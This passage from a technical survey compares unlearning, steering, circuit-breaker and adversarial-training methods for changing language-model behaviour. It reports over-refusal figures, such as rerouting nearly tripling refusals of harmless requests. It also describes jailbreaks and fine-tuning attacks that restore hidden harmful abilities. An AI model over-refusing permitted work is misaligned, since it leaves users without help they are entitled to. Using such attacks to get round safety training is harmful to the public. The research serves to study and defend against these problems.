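| Representation-based | 42.9 | 62.5 | 9.85 |
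| LOCUS | 38.9 | 64.9 | 8.91 |

LOCUS dominates the other methods in this comparison, and it mostly affected the subject it targeted. A version aimed at biology lowered the biology score from 64.8% to 37.8%, while the cybersecurity and chemistry scores each fell by less than a point. But the comparison leaves out NPO and CLUE, and a hazardous-knowledge score of 38.9% is still well above the 25% expected from guessing.

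Das and Roy also varied the share of weights open to training. With 1% of them, the hazardous score was 41.2% and the model kept 96.1% of its general performance. With 5%, the figures were 38.8% and 91.8%. The first 20.9 points of forgetting therefore cost 3.9% of general performance, and the next 2.4 points cost another 4.3%. (The 1% understates the size of the edit, because the projection stage alters whole matrices.)

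Localization seems to matter most. When Das and Roy left out one stage at a time, leaving out localization worsened the trade-off most in all three models. Protecting retained abilities helped less. At a hazardous score of about 43%, it raised the share of general performance kept from 94.8% to 95.7%. In a separate test, small sets of located components produced more forgetting than random sets of the same size. The gap narrowed as the sets grew, since a large random set is likely to include some of the right components.

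### Why some items are harder to remove

The frontier also depends on which items the model has to forget. Cheng and colleagues estimate an item's difficulty before unlearning by comparing its circuit with two reference circuits. To build these, they run unlearning several times and find the items that it consistently removes and those that consistently survive. If s_E is the similarity of an item's circuit to the easy reference and s_H its similarity to the hard one, the difficulty score is

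(1 − s_E) / [(1 − s_E) + (1 − s_H)]

An item with similarities of 0.8 and 0.4 scores 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.6) = 0.25, which makes it fairly easy. Easy items tended to use short paths through the earlier and middle layers, while hard items tended to use longer paths that reached the late layers.

Cheng and colleagues used the score to choose new forget sets from *TOFU* and applied four unlearning methods with unchanged settings. The averages are in percent, and higher is better in every column.

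| Forget set | Forgetting | Retained answers | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 61.1 | 68.0 | 75.3 |
| Standard | 57.8 | 66.7 | 75.5 |
| Hard | 43.7 | 64.3 | 73.1 |

The hard forget set produced 14.1 points less forgetting and more collateral damage than the standard one, so raising the strength to make up the difference would probably cause still more damage. Two frontiers are comparable only if their forget sets are similarly difficult. Forecasting with the score takes extra compute, however, because the reference circuits require trial runs of unlearning. The score also depends somewhat on the method used in those runs, as scores from two different unlearning losses had a correlation of 0.76.

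### When the circuit moves during training

CLUE and LOCUS both locate components in the original model and then train them, which assumes that the same components will still matter as the weights change. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), a group that includes CLUE's lead developers, dispute that assumption in *Navigating by Old Maps*. They tracked circuits in Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B during fine-tuning and found large shifts, even for tasks the models already did well. Attention components shifted much more than MLPs, the blocks between attention layers that store much of a model's factual knowledge.

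Training only the components in the original circuit may therefore freeze others that the model will need later. One test of this compared training the located components with training a random set of the same size and the same mix of attention and MLP components. On arithmetic, both did better than training every weight, but the located set had no substantial advantage over the random one. Much of the benefit seems to come from training fewer components, regardless of which ones.

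They then compared unlearning hazardous biology, which depends mainly on stored knowledge, with unlearning induction (the skill of continuing a repeated pattern), which depends mainly on attention. The table gives accuracy in percent, with OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, as the retained task.

| To be forgotten | Components trained | Forget task | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | All | 31.5 | 46.7 |
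| Biology | Random | 28.4 | 44.1 |
| Biology | Located | 26.4 | 45.7 |
| Induction | All | 12.7 | 32.4 |
| Induction | Random | 4.8 | 35.9 |
| Induction | Located | 4.5 | 36.7 |

For biology, locating the components improved forgetting by 2.0 points and retention by 1.6 points over choosing them at random. For induction, the gains were 0.3 and 0.8 points. This fits the paper's explanation that localization looks effective because researchers usually test it on factual knowledge, whose circuits move less. It also makes LOCUS's advantage over random sets less surprising, since LOCUS targeted only hazardous knowledge and trained for only 100 steps.

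The objection is therefore strongest for behaviours that work like skills, and unwanted behaviours such as sycophancy may be closer to skills than to facts. Neither CLUE nor LOCUS has been tested on sycophancy. A possible remedy is to fine-tune a copy of the model, locate the circuit in that copy, and then train only those components in the original. On arithmetic, this worked clearly better than using the original circuit, but it requires an extra training run.

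## Training a model's internal representations

Ablation targets the heads, neurons or weights behind a behaviour, while representation engineering works with patterns of activation across whole layers, regardless of which parts produce them. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) presented it as a research programme in *Representation Engineering* and compared it to studying a brain through the activity of populations of neurons.

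### Reading a concept, then controlling it

The survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) divides representation engineering into reading and control. Reading means finding a direction in the activations that stands for a concept. Zou and colleagues write prompts that evoke the concept, for example by asking how much honesty a text contains, and fit a linear model to the resulting activations to get the direction. For a behaviour such as lying, they compare activations from a task that requires the behaviour with those from a task that does not.

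Control changes the model's activations along that direction. Using it to make models more honest raised accuracy on TruthfulQA by 18.1 points without labelled examples. Adding the vector while the model runs is ordinary activation steering. The programme also included low-rank representation adaptation, which makes the change permanent by training LoRA weights with a loss on the activations instead of the output text. Most later methods also change the weights.

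### Turning a steering vector into weight edits

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, write a steering vector into the weights without any training. They edit only the attention heads and MLP neurons whose output already points clearly along the vector v or against it. If W is a component's output matrix and μ its average input, the cosine similarity g = cos(v, Wμ) measures this alignment. The edit is

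ΔW = λv̂k̂ᵀ, where k̂ = Wᵀv / ‖Wᵀv‖

λ = sign(g) · max(|g| − ρa, 0) / [ρ(1 − a)]

The vector v̂ is v rescaled to length 1, so the component's output changes only along the steering direction. The factor k̂ makes the change largest on inputs for which the component already writes strongly along v or against it. Raising a restricts the edit to fewer components, and lowering ρ makes the edits larger. With ρ = 0.4 and a = 0.5, a component with g = 0.6 gets λ = 2, one with g = −0.3 gets λ = −0.5, and one with g = 0.1 is unchanged. Halving ρ changes the first two values of λ to 5 and −2.

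Steer2Edit improved on steering at inference. Sun and colleagues compared its edits with three steering methods at equal accuracy on unrelated tasks such as mathematics and programming. On average, the edits beat the best steering method by 17.2% on refusing jailbreak prompts, 9.8% on preferring true answers and 12.2% on shortening a model's reasoning. The exception was safety on Mistral-7B, where contrastive activation addition did about as well. Steer2Edit has three settings to tune, while ordinary steering often has only a coefficient, so part of its lead may come from trying more combinations of settings.

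The edits may explain why steering at one layer sometimes fails. Safety and truthfulness depended mainly on a few attention heads, but reasoning length depended on MLP neurons spread over many layers. The two methods that steered a single layer barely shortened the reasoning.

### Rerouting harmful activations

Refusal training teaches a model to begin with a refusal. If a prompt gets past that beginning, the activations that produce harmful text are still available. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, try to make those activations unusable. Their method, representation rerouting, trains LoRA weights with two losses. If h₀ is an activation in the original model and h is the activation in the trained model on the same text, the losses are

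L_s = max[0, cos(h₀, h)] on harmful text

L_r = ‖h − h₀‖ on text to retain

L_s pushes harmful activations away from their original direction until the two are perpendicular, and then stops. Gradient difference has no such stopping point. RMU pushes activations towards a fixed random direction instead, and that loss failed to converge when the researchers tried it here. L_r holds activations on ordinary text where they were. At step t of T, the total loss is

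L = α(1 − t/2T)L_s + α(t/2T)L_r

Training starts with rerouting alone and ends with equal weights on the two losses. α multiplies both losses, so raising it does not change their balance. The strength of the intervention also depends on the number of training steps and the choice of data. Leaving examples of refusals out of the retain set made the model resist attacks better but lose more capability.

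A model that already refuses harmful requests may not produce the activations that training is supposed to reroute. The researchers therefore deleted the requests from some of the harmful training examples and kept only the responses.

The next table shows the results without any attack. MT-Bench is a conversation test scored out of 10, and the benchmark score is the average accuracy on six tests of knowledge and reasoning.

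| Model | Version | Harmful requests answered (%) | MT-Bench | Benchmarks (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Original | 57.8 | 7.60 | 65.4 | 2.0 |
| Mistral 7B | Rerouted | 4.9 | 7.53 | 65.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | Original | 12.4 | 8.05 | 68.8 | 2.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | Rerouted | 1.2 | 8.00 | 68.3 | 6.2 |

Rerouting barely lowered benchmark scores, but it nearly tripled Llama's refusals of harmless requests. The measured capability loss therefore depends on whether the tests of preserved capabilities include such requests. A Mistral model trained against one type of attack did worse than the rerouted one, answering 16.5% of harmful requests and scoring 6.00 on MT-Bench.

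These comparisons do not include steering at inference. The nearest alternative was probing, in which a small classifier reads the activations and stops the response if they look harmful. Zou and colleagues set the probes to refuse harmless requests about as often as rerouting did. Across five conditions, four of them attacks, the better probe let through 14.3% of harmful requests on Mistral and 6.8% on Llama, compared with 11.2% and 3.1% for rerouting. Changing the activations worked somewhat better than monitoring them, although Schwinn (2024) argues in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* that the original evaluation may have overestimated the method's robustness.

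### Replacing harmful information with noise

Fine-tuning often hides an ability instead of removing it. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes evidence that it can add a thin "wrapper" around the ability, and that removing the wrapper restores the original behaviour. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, aim to remove the information itself, so that someone who obtains the weights cannot easily train the harmful behaviour back in. Their loss has three parts:

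L = L_r + αN − βL_f

L_r is the loss on harmless text, and L_f is the loss on harmful text. The middle term, N, measures how far the activations on harmful text are from random noise, and training reduces it at every layer. Without N, this is gradient difference. Raising L_f alone can make the model write harmful text badly while its earlier layers still carry the information needed to write it well. The weights α and β set the strength of the intervention, and L_r protects general ability.

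The benefit of this method appears only when an attacker fine-tunes the model. Before any tampering, Llama 2 7B Chat had an average harmfulness score of 0.05 on harmful questions both with and without the method, so an ordinary frontier would show no benefit. The target effect therefore has to be resistance to fine-tuning attacks. Steering at inference cannot provide this resistance, because anyone with the weights can run the model without the steering vector.

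Rosati and colleagues report no loss of general capability. They also test whether the defended model can still learn harmless tasks about as quickly and as well as the original. Few other evaluations check whether a defense impairs this kind of learning, but it matters to anyone who releases a model for others to adapt.

### Training against attacks on the activations

Latent adversarial training treats steering as an attack and teaches the model to withstand it. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, give each harmful request a good response y and a bad one ỹ, then alternate between two steps:

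1. Find a disturbance δ, no longer than ε, that makes the bad response as likely as possible: minimise L(h + δ, ỹ) over δ.
2. Keep that disturbance in place and train the weights to give the good response anyway: minimise L(h + δ, y) over the weights.

The disturbance resembles a steering vector computed separately for each prompt. In most experiments it acts on the prompt's tokens at four layers spread through the network. The limit ε sets the intervention's strength, because a larger ε requires the model to resist bigger changes. To preserve ordinary behaviour, the researchers either mix in normal fine-tuning on harmless conversations or penalise the model's KL divergence from the original model on those conversations. The KL penalty generally worked better.

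Llama 3 8B was tested with direct harmful requests and five kinds of jailbreak. The average success rate across these six tests was 19.6% for the original model, 6.0% after refusal training, and 1.8% after refusal training combined with adversarial training. MMLU accuracy was 63.8%, 63.9% and 61.3% respectively. Refusal training therefore left accuracy almost unchanged, while adding adversarial training lowered the success rate by a further 4.2 points and accuracy by 2.6 points. Part of that change may come from a separate kind of adversarial training, on the input embeddings, which the combined version also used.

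On Llama 2 7B, the combined training caused less over-refusal than refusal training. It lowered the share of harmless requests the model answered from 97.6% to 96.2%, while refusal training lowered it to 93.6%. Sheshadri and colleagues compare latent adversarial training with other kinds of training, so these results do not show how its trade-off compares with that of steering at inference.

### Steering during fine-tuning

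Preventative steering uses a vector during training so that the model does not need it afterwards. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced it in 2025 with their work on persona vectors, which represent character traits such as sycophancy or a tendency to hallucinate. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that researchers can build a persona vector from just a written description of the trait.

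Adding a trait's vector to a model's activations during training can help prevent the model from learning that trait. Suppose some training data would normally shift the activations by 3 units towards hallucination. If the developer adds 2 units during training, the weights have to supply only 1, and only that unit remains when the developer removes the vector afterwards. If the developer adds 4 units, the weights would learn a shift of 1 unit in the opposite direction, leaving less of the trait than before training. Real networks are not this simple, but the example shows why the coefficient, which scales the vector, sets the strength of the intervention. Concept ablation fine-tuning, by contrast, removes the unwanted direction during training.

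*Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, from Anthropic's fellowship programme, compares the method with steering at inference. The researchers taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 1,000 facts about events after its training data ended, using 20 question-and-answer versions of each. Learning new facts can make a model hallucinate more, perhaps because it becomes more willing to state things it is unsure of. The researchers then increased each kind of steering until hallucination returned to its level before fine-tuning, a score of about 20 out of 100.

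| Method | Coefficient | Accuracy on new facts (%) | Effect on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | – | 6 | – |
| Plain fine-tuning | – | 93 | – |
| Steering at inference | 2.0 | 37 | Substantial loss |
| Preventative steering | 1.25 | 79 | Largely preserved |

Fine-tuning added 87 points of accuracy. When both methods suppressed hallucination equally, steering at inference kept 31 of those points and preventative steering kept 73. Preventative steering did better on both new facts and general knowledge. Comparing the methods at equal suppression is fair in one respect, but the experiment steered at every layer, which can be much more damaging at inference than steering at one well-chosen layer. It also used only one model and 20 hallucination questions.

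The original work reported little or no loss of general ability on MMLU, but one reader objected that its own graphs showed a larger one. When the training data encouraged an "evil" persona, a coefficient of 1.0 reduced the trait score from about 90 to about 50, while MMLU accuracy fell from about 58% to about 50%. A drop of 8 points would exceed even a 5-point limit on capability loss.

The follow-up does not address this objection directly, but it offers some evidence against it. Besides the new-facts experiment, the researchers applied preventative steering while training on correct medical answers and on the model's own text. MMLU accuracy hardly changed, and sycophancy and hallucination fell from their normal levels to almost zero. These results show that the method can cause little capability loss on harmless data with one Qwen model, but they don't establish how much it caused in the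 case the reader described. A developer would therefore need to measure the loss with the actual model, data and coefficient.

### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting applies the same idea with an instruction. During fine-tuning, the developer adds a prompt that asks for the unwanted trait, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant." The instruction can then account for the trait in the training data, and the developer leaves the instruction out after training. The developer controls the strength mainly through the wording, which is much harder to adjust gradually than a coefficient.

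In comparisons on several fine-tuning tasks, preventative steering usually suppressed the unwanted trait at least as well as inoculation prompting. In one task, Gemma 2B learned to solve mathematics problems from conversations in which the user was always right, which also taught it to agree with users who were wrong. Preventative steering reduced this sycophancy more than inoculation prompting did, without reducing mathematical ability. That result required a steering vector built from prompts similar to the training task, and a vector built from more general prompts did worse than inoculation prompting.

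Inoculation prompting can also leave the trait dependent on the instruction. When the researchers put the instruction back after training, the unwanted behaviour usually returned more strongly in models trained with inoculation prompting. The comparison is less informative about broad misalignment. Both methods eliminated it, but it appeared in under 3% of responses even without them, and the test had only eight questions.

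### Using a refusal vector in preference training

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, treat preventative steering and inoculation prompting as two ways of "explaining away" a concept, so that training is less likely to build it into the weights. They tested the idea on four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Preference training (DPO) had made all four comply with harmful requests more often. In one widely used dataset, part of the cause was that some preferred responses complied with such requests.

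The researchers built a refusal vector from each model before DPO and used it in four ways:

- Amplifying steering pushes activations on preferred responses towards compliance, so that the weights have to learn more refusal to compensate.
- Explaining-away steering acts on the rejected responses, so that the vector accounts for the data's preference against refusals.
- Filtering drops the 5% of examples that most clearly prefer compliance to refusal.
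- Reward shaping leaves the activations alone and changes the loss.

For reward shaping, let s⁺ and s⁻ measure how strongly the preferred and rejected responses express refusal, and let Δ measure how far training has already favoured the preferred one. The loss is

−log σ[βΔ − w(s⁺ − s⁻)]

where σ is the logistic function, β is DPO's usual scaling constant and w is the strength. Training then learns less from pairs that prefer compliance and more from pairs that prefer refusal. These are the results for Tulu 3 70B, in percent, with accuracy averaged over 17 reasoning and mathematics tasks:

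| Training | Harmful responses | Harmless prompts answered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.4 | 88.4 | 50.7 |
| Ordinary DPO | 19.7 | 97.6 | 62.3 |
| Amplifying steering | 17.9 | 98.4 | 62.9 |
| Explaining-away steering | 8.8 | 98.8 | 62.4 |
| Filtering | 5.0 | 94.0 | 62.2 |
| Reward shaping | 0.3 | 85.6 | 63.1 |

Explaining-away steering beat ordinary DPO on all three measures. Reward shaping looks best if accuracy is the only protected measure, but the share of harmless prompts answered was 12 points lower than after ordinary DPO. In three of the four models, that share was also lower than before DPO. Each intervention's row shows the best setting the researchers tried, so the scores are probably a little optimistic. The comparison covers only training methods and does not test whether any of them improves on steering at inference. The researchers dropped inoculation prompting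 from this experiment because it gave no consistent gains.

The effect of w also depends on the behaviour. When reward shaping was used to make a model more playful, playfulness rose steadily with w while accuracy fell roughly linearly. General sycophancy hardly changed, even at strengths that reduced accuracy, probably because the preference data contained few clear examples of it.

To test how each kind of training had changed refusal inside the model, Bhalla and colleagues then steered the trained models with the original refusal vector at a range of coefficients and recorded how often the models refused. In models trained with amplifying steering, the vector was less effective at pushing them towards compliance. A vector rebuilt from the trained model was also weaker, though by less, so a simple rotation of the refusal direction cannot fully explain the change. The other methods largely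 preserved the vector's effect.

Researchers have suggested that a model trained to overcome a fixed steering vector at one layer may learn a way around it. Some developers might welcome this, because it could make refusal harder to remove by steering. But a developer who plans to steer the finished model cannot assume that the old vector and coefficient will still work, and should rebuild the vector and repeat the coefficient sweep after training.

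## Comparing the techniques on shared measures

Most of the frontiers described so far come from separate studies, with different models, targets and tests. They show how each technique behaves, but they cannot show which one gives the largest target effect for a given loss. A fair comparison has to meet six conditions:

- All the techniques start from the same model.
- They have the same target, and the same test measures it.
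- The researcher compares damage at an equal target effect, or effects at equal damage.
- The protected suite is the same for all of them.
- Each technique gets the same tuning effort.
- Prompting is one of the options, because an instruction in plain language costs almost nothing to try.

### How unequal tuning changes the winner

When every method is trained with the same settings, the choice of settings can determine which method scores best. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* compares two unlearning methods, KL minimisation and RMU, on the image-and-text model LLaVA-1.5-7B. The score is average accuracy on held-out retain questions minus that on held-out forget questions. At a learning rate of 0.00001, RMU scored clearly higher and KL minimisation seemed to have no effect, but at 0.00005 KL minimisation scored higher by a wide margin. Five of the eight earlier benchmarks the paper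 reviews used one configuration for every method.

Tuning each method separately still gives different rankings on different models. Among nine methods tuned this way, KL minimisation came third on LLaVA but seventh on Qwen3-VL-8B, while SCRUB came fourth on LLaVA and first on Qwen3-VL-8B. Gradient difference, one of the oldest and simplest methods, came first on LLaVA and second on Qwen3-VL-8B.

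Shkabrii and colleagues use a protocol that other researchers could copy. Within each benchmark, they give every unlearning method the same model, data, optimizer, batch size, training length and random seed. They run each method with a range of its own settings and report the frontier over all the runs. Methods with more settings still get more runs, which gives them more chances of a lucky result, so researchers should also report the number of runs.

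A fair comparison also requires unlearning methods to be tested on the same kind of knowledge. In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, facts added by fine-tuning mostly disappeared within the first pass of unlearning, while knowledge from pre-training faded much more slowly under the same settings. A method tested on fine-tuned facts about invented authors may therefore look stronger than one tested on real knowledge from pre-training.

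### Which techniques researchers have compared

No published study appears to compare all five techniques under these conditions. The best evidence on shared measures covers steering, prompting and ordinary fine-tuning. Sun and colleagues compared steering with weight edits at equal accuracy on unrelated tasks, and the experiments on preventative steering matched two methods on hallucination. The comparison of SKOP with LoRA used only one LoRA configuration. Researchers have mostly compared unlearning algorithms (including those that first locate a circuit) with one another, and refusal training with other kinds of training.

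Comparing all five techniques would require a target that all of them can change, which may not exist. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) compares steering with variants of representation misdirection, the approach behind RMU, on Zephyr-7B and Mistral-7B. Both approaches used the same kind of concept vector. Raising the steering coefficient improved TruthfulQA scores but did not make the models unlearn hazardous knowledge. The vector appears to have represented the behaviour that TruthfulQA measures, so the result does not rule out that steering with a vector built to suppress hazardous answers could work, although the knowledge would remain in the weights.

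Refusal of harmful requests would be a better shared target, since steering, refusal training, ablation and representation engineering can all change it. The comparison could also include unlearning if the test measured only whether the model gives usable harmful information, not why it fails to.

### Steering, prompting and fine-tuning on one graph

The broadest shared comparison is SteerScope, which Yang and colleagues released in October 2026. It compares 23 methods, including 19 kinds of activation steering, two kinds of prompting, LoRA and full fine-tuning. It tests how well each method makes the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B work a given concept into their answers to ordinary requests. It uses 500 concepts, each with 72 pairs of responses in which one response expresses the concept and the other does not. It tests full fine-tuning on only 20 concepts because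 of the method's cost.

Prompt Steering, the main prompting baseline, has another language model write an instruction for each concept and puts it before the user's request. Simple Prompt Steering uses one fixed sentence with the concept's name filled in.

Of the 15 metrics, one measures the target effect: GPT-4o-mini rates from 0 to 2 how clearly each answer expresses the concept. Eleven measure side effects:

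- relevance to the user's request and fluency, also rated from 0 to 2;
- knowledge, language understanding, simple mathematics and exact instruction following;
- truthfulness and two kinds of social bias;
- unsafe answers to harmful requests and refusals of harmless ones.

The other three metrics measure how well a method transfers to other languages, how much training data it needs, and how much its results depend on which examples it gets.

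To combine the side effects, Yang and colleagues divide each loss by the range of its scale and take the average:

composite = (1/11) Σ (yⱼ − y′ⱼ) / sⱼ

Here yⱼ and y′ⱼ are the scores on metric j before and after the intervention, and sⱼ is 2 for the two rated metrics and 1 for the rest. The sign flips for metrics where a lower score is better. A composite of 0.10 means an average loss of a tenth of the scale. Unlike Raj's rule, this average lets a gain on one test offset a loss on another. A composite of 0.12 could mean a moderate loss on every test or a severe loss on one.

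On both models, no activation steering method raised concept expression more than Prompt Steering did without also having a larger composite side effect. For example, A-PSR, which learns a direction at every layer and adjusts its strength at each token, raised concept expression by 1.20 points on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger one, with composite side effects of 0.11 and 0.12.

Prompting occupied one point on the frontier, however, and did not dominate steering, because A-PSR could reach larger effects with more capability loss. Most steering methods were tested at 14 strengths and each kind of prompt at only one, which gave steering more chances to do well. LoRA and full fine-tuning were also tested at a single strength, so their results provide little evidence of what shorter or longer training would have achieved.

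The wording of a prompt also affects how strongly it intervenes. In a test with 50 concepts on the larger model, the fixed sentence told the model to include the concept even if the answer made no sense. It raised concept expression by 1.45 points and lowered relevance by 0.51, while the tailored prompts raised expression by 1.08 and lowered relevance by 0.04. Testing several wordings would produce a trade-off curve for prompting.

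### Trained and untrained steering

Steering methods that learn from the model's outputs generally had better trade-offs than those that calculate a direction without training. In the 50-concept test on Gemma-2-2B, DiffMean, which subtracts one average activation from another, raised concept expression by 0.31 points and lowered fluency by 0.26. A-PSR raised concept expression by 1.31 and lowered fluency by 0.07.

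Yang and colleagues suggest that training helps because it gives the method feedback on the task, whereas a difference of averages places no direct limit on what else changes. The kind of feedback seems to matter. A linear probe, which learns to recognise the concept in activations rather than produce it, raised expression by just 0.11 points on the smaller model and 0.23 on the larger one. Training on outputs does not always produce large gains either. A simple vector trained to raise the probability of the desired responses gained 0.71 points on the smaller model but only 0.19 on the larger one.

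Trained methods can also need more data. DiffMean and HyperSteer, which uses a separate network to generate steering vectors from descriptions, kept much of their effect with a few examples, but A-PSR and LoRA needed more. With 24 labelled examples per concept instead of 144, A-PSR scored below Prompt Steering on a combined measure of concept expression, relevance and fluency. It scored above Prompt Steering in a separate test with the full data.

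### When the ranking changes

On the larger model, methods that did well on one side effect tended to do well on others, but on the smaller model the pattern was mixed. Yang and colleagues suspect that the smaller model already failed many of the harder questions, which would hide any further damage. The main exception was refusal of harmless requests, which had weak or negative correlations with most other side effects, so developers cannot use MMLU or fluency as a substitute for measuring it.

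Equal weights are arbitrary, so the researchers drew a million random sets of weights for the eleven side effects and checked whether any other method dominated Prompt Steering under each set. When every set of weights was equally likely, no method dominated it in 99.8% of draws on the smaller model and 99.9% on the larger one. When most of the weight fell on a few side effects, the figures dropped to 88.6% and 92.1%. The finding is therefore robust for a developer with broad concerns, but one who cares about only two or three abilities might find a steering method that beats prompting.

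### The same interventions in other languages

Yang and colleagues built the interventions with English data, chose one strength for each, then tested them on matching requests in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. These are some of the changes on Gemma-2-2B, in points on the 0-to-2 scales, relative to the unsteered model in the same language. The figures for other languages are averages over the four.

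| Method | Concept gain, English | Concept gain, other | Relevance loss, English | Relevance loss, other | Fluency loss, English | Fluency loss, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Steering | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 1.34 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| HyperSteer | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.16 | 0.45 |
| RePS | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.82 | 0.17 | 0.43 |
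| FLAS | 1.06 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.15 | 0.28 |

HyperSteer had the same effect in the other languages as in English but did more than twice the damage. A developer who checked only that the behaviour carried over would have missed the extra damage. Of the 13 methods with a clear effect in English, 11 reduced relevance more in the other languages and 9 reduced fluency more. FLAS, a trained method that moves activations in several small steps, was unusual in losing more than half of its effect in the other languages.

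The larger model showed a similar pattern, with 14 of 15 methods losing more relevance and 10 losing more fluency. But A-PSR kept 96% of its combined score there, about the same as Prompt Steering's 95%, so poor transfer is not inherent to steering.

### Why the result may not carry over to safety

SteerScope's two models date from 2024 and are much smaller than leading models in 2026. All the single-layer steering methods used layer 20, which is 77% of the way through the smaller model and 48% of the way through the larger one. Raj's best layers varied between models, so searching for the best layer in each model might have improved some of these results. The ratings are also imprecise. In an earlier check of the same judge, its ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.58, about the same as the 0.57 between different people.

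The choice of task matters more. Most of the concepts are harmless subjects that the model has to bring into answers where they may not belong, so doing the task well almost requires some loss of relevance. Safety interventions more often have to remove a behaviour, and prompting may be worse at that.

*On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) compared the task of writing about one of 60 concepts, such as carrots, with the task of avoiding toxic text in response to prompts designed to provoke it. The study used prompting, LoRA fine-tuning and three steering methods on three Qwen3 models and SmolLM3-3B, each in an only pre-trained and an instruction-tuned version.

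Prompting and fine-tuning added concepts better than steering did and produced more fluent text. However, all three steering methods removed toxicity better than prompting or fine-tuning did. One possible reason is that an instruction to be polite competes with a provocative prompt, whereas a steering vector acts regardless of the prompt. The comparison tested removal only on toxicity, so other behaviours need separate tests.

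Macocco and colleagues also found that steering could barely add concepts to instruction-tuned models. This seems to conflict with SteerScope, where A-PSR had a large effect on two such models. Differences in steering strength may explain this. Macocco and colleagues recommend a sweep of the steering settings but do not appear to have made one for this comparison, and their steered models wrote almost the same text as the unsteered ones, as expected from a dose near the start of the curve. They also used simpler steering methods, which had small effects in SteerScope too. Their finding that steering had less effect on larger models calls for similar caution, because the same coefficient can be a different relative dose in each model.

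In one study, the perplexity of the generated text, measured with a separate model, did not correlate with a judge's fluency ratings. A passage that repeated "carrots are carrot" had a perplexity of 4.3, while a short, grammatical question about the sound of a carrot had 50.3. The type-token ratio (the number of different words divided by the total) correlated with judged fluency at 0.81. The ratio worked because the worst outputs were repetitive, so it could miss subtler damage.

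### The harmonic mean

Since curves can cross, researchers often want a single number for each method. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, the source of SteerScope's list of concepts, rate each answer from 0 to 2 for concept expression (C), relevance to the instruction (I) and fluency (F), then take the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

AxBench scores each response on how well it expresses the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently. The overall score is zero if any of the three is zero, so gibberish scores zero however often it mentions the concept. AxBench chooses each method's strength on half of the instructions and tests it on the other half. Prompting came first on Gemma-2 models and fine-tuning second. The only steering method that could compete was ReFT-r1, which learns a single direction from labelled examples.

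The score measures only the quality of the answer, not mathematics, bias or refusals. It also fixes how much a gain in concept expression offsets a loss of relevance. If an answer is fully relevant and fluent but lacks the concept, raising C from 0 to 1 lifts the score from 0 to 1.5. If an answer has full marks, lowering I from 2 to 1 reduces the score only from 2 to 1.5. The first point of concept expression therefore changes the score three times as much as the first lost point of relevance.

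The next table shows how much this matters, using Yang and colleagues' English results for Gemma-2-2B. LoReFT is a trained method that changes activations within a small set of directions. The harmonic column is the average rise in the harmonic mean. The net column is the concept gain minus the two losses, weighting every point equally.

| Method | Concept gain | Relevance loss | Fluency loss | Harmonic | Net |
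|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-PSR | 1.312 | 0.484 | 0.068 | 0.947 | 0.760 |
| LoReFT | 1.207 | 0.420 | 0.038 | 0.877 | 0.749 |
| Prompt Steering | 0.957 | 0.111 | 0.014 | 0.844 | 0.832 |
| LoRA | 1.078 | 0.304 | 0.028 | 0.798 | 0.746 |

A-PSR ranks first by the harmonic mean and Prompt Steering ranks third, but Prompt Steering ranks first by net gain. Neither score is wrong, because no method in the table dominates another and any ranking of them depends on how much weight relevance is given.

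*Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) uses a score that is a weighted average of unsafe responses and over-refusals. The paper weights both equally by default and recommends other weights for different uses, such as less weight on safety for a coding assistant. The weights are explicit, so a reader who disagrees with them can change them.

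*Large Language Model Unlearning for Source Code* (2025) avoids weighting the measures by scoring each method on the share of other methods it dominates. All four methods in the table would score zero. If HyperSteer were added, Prompt Steering and LoRA would each rise to 25%, because both dominate it. The score depends on which other methods are compared, so a researcher could raise a method's score by adding weak ones.

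### Area above a retention threshold

For unlearning, Zhang and colleagues plotted forgetting against retention for versions of the model saved during training. They discarded every version whose retention was below a threshold and calculated the area under the rest of the curve. RULE, their own method, had the largest area at every threshold they tried, from 0.4 to 0.7. They chose 0.4 as the lowest threshold because they considered a model with retention below that to have collapsed.

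An area uses the whole curve, so one lucky strength has less influence. But a method also scores higher for covering a wide range of retention levels, even if a developer would use only one of them. The areas for gradient ascent and SimNPO fell to zero once the threshold reached 0.6, although the paper's main results include versions of both with retention above 75%. This may be because only one point remained on each curve, and a single point has no area. If so, a zero could mean that the researchers saved too few versions in that range.

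### A cut-off on damage

Khan and colleagues ranked unlearning methods by leakage, but only among those that kept perplexity on the retained answers at or below 10. They acknowledge that this limit is a practical choice, so they also published the frontier without it. When GPT-2 Medium had to forget whole answers from *TOFU*, the choice of limit produced three different winners:

| Perplexity limit | Method with least leakage | Leakage (%) | Perplexity |
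|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | SELU | 92.9 | 1.29 |
| 5 to 50 | GraphSU | 46.8 | 3.27 |
| 80 | GRU | 38.1 | 79.11 |

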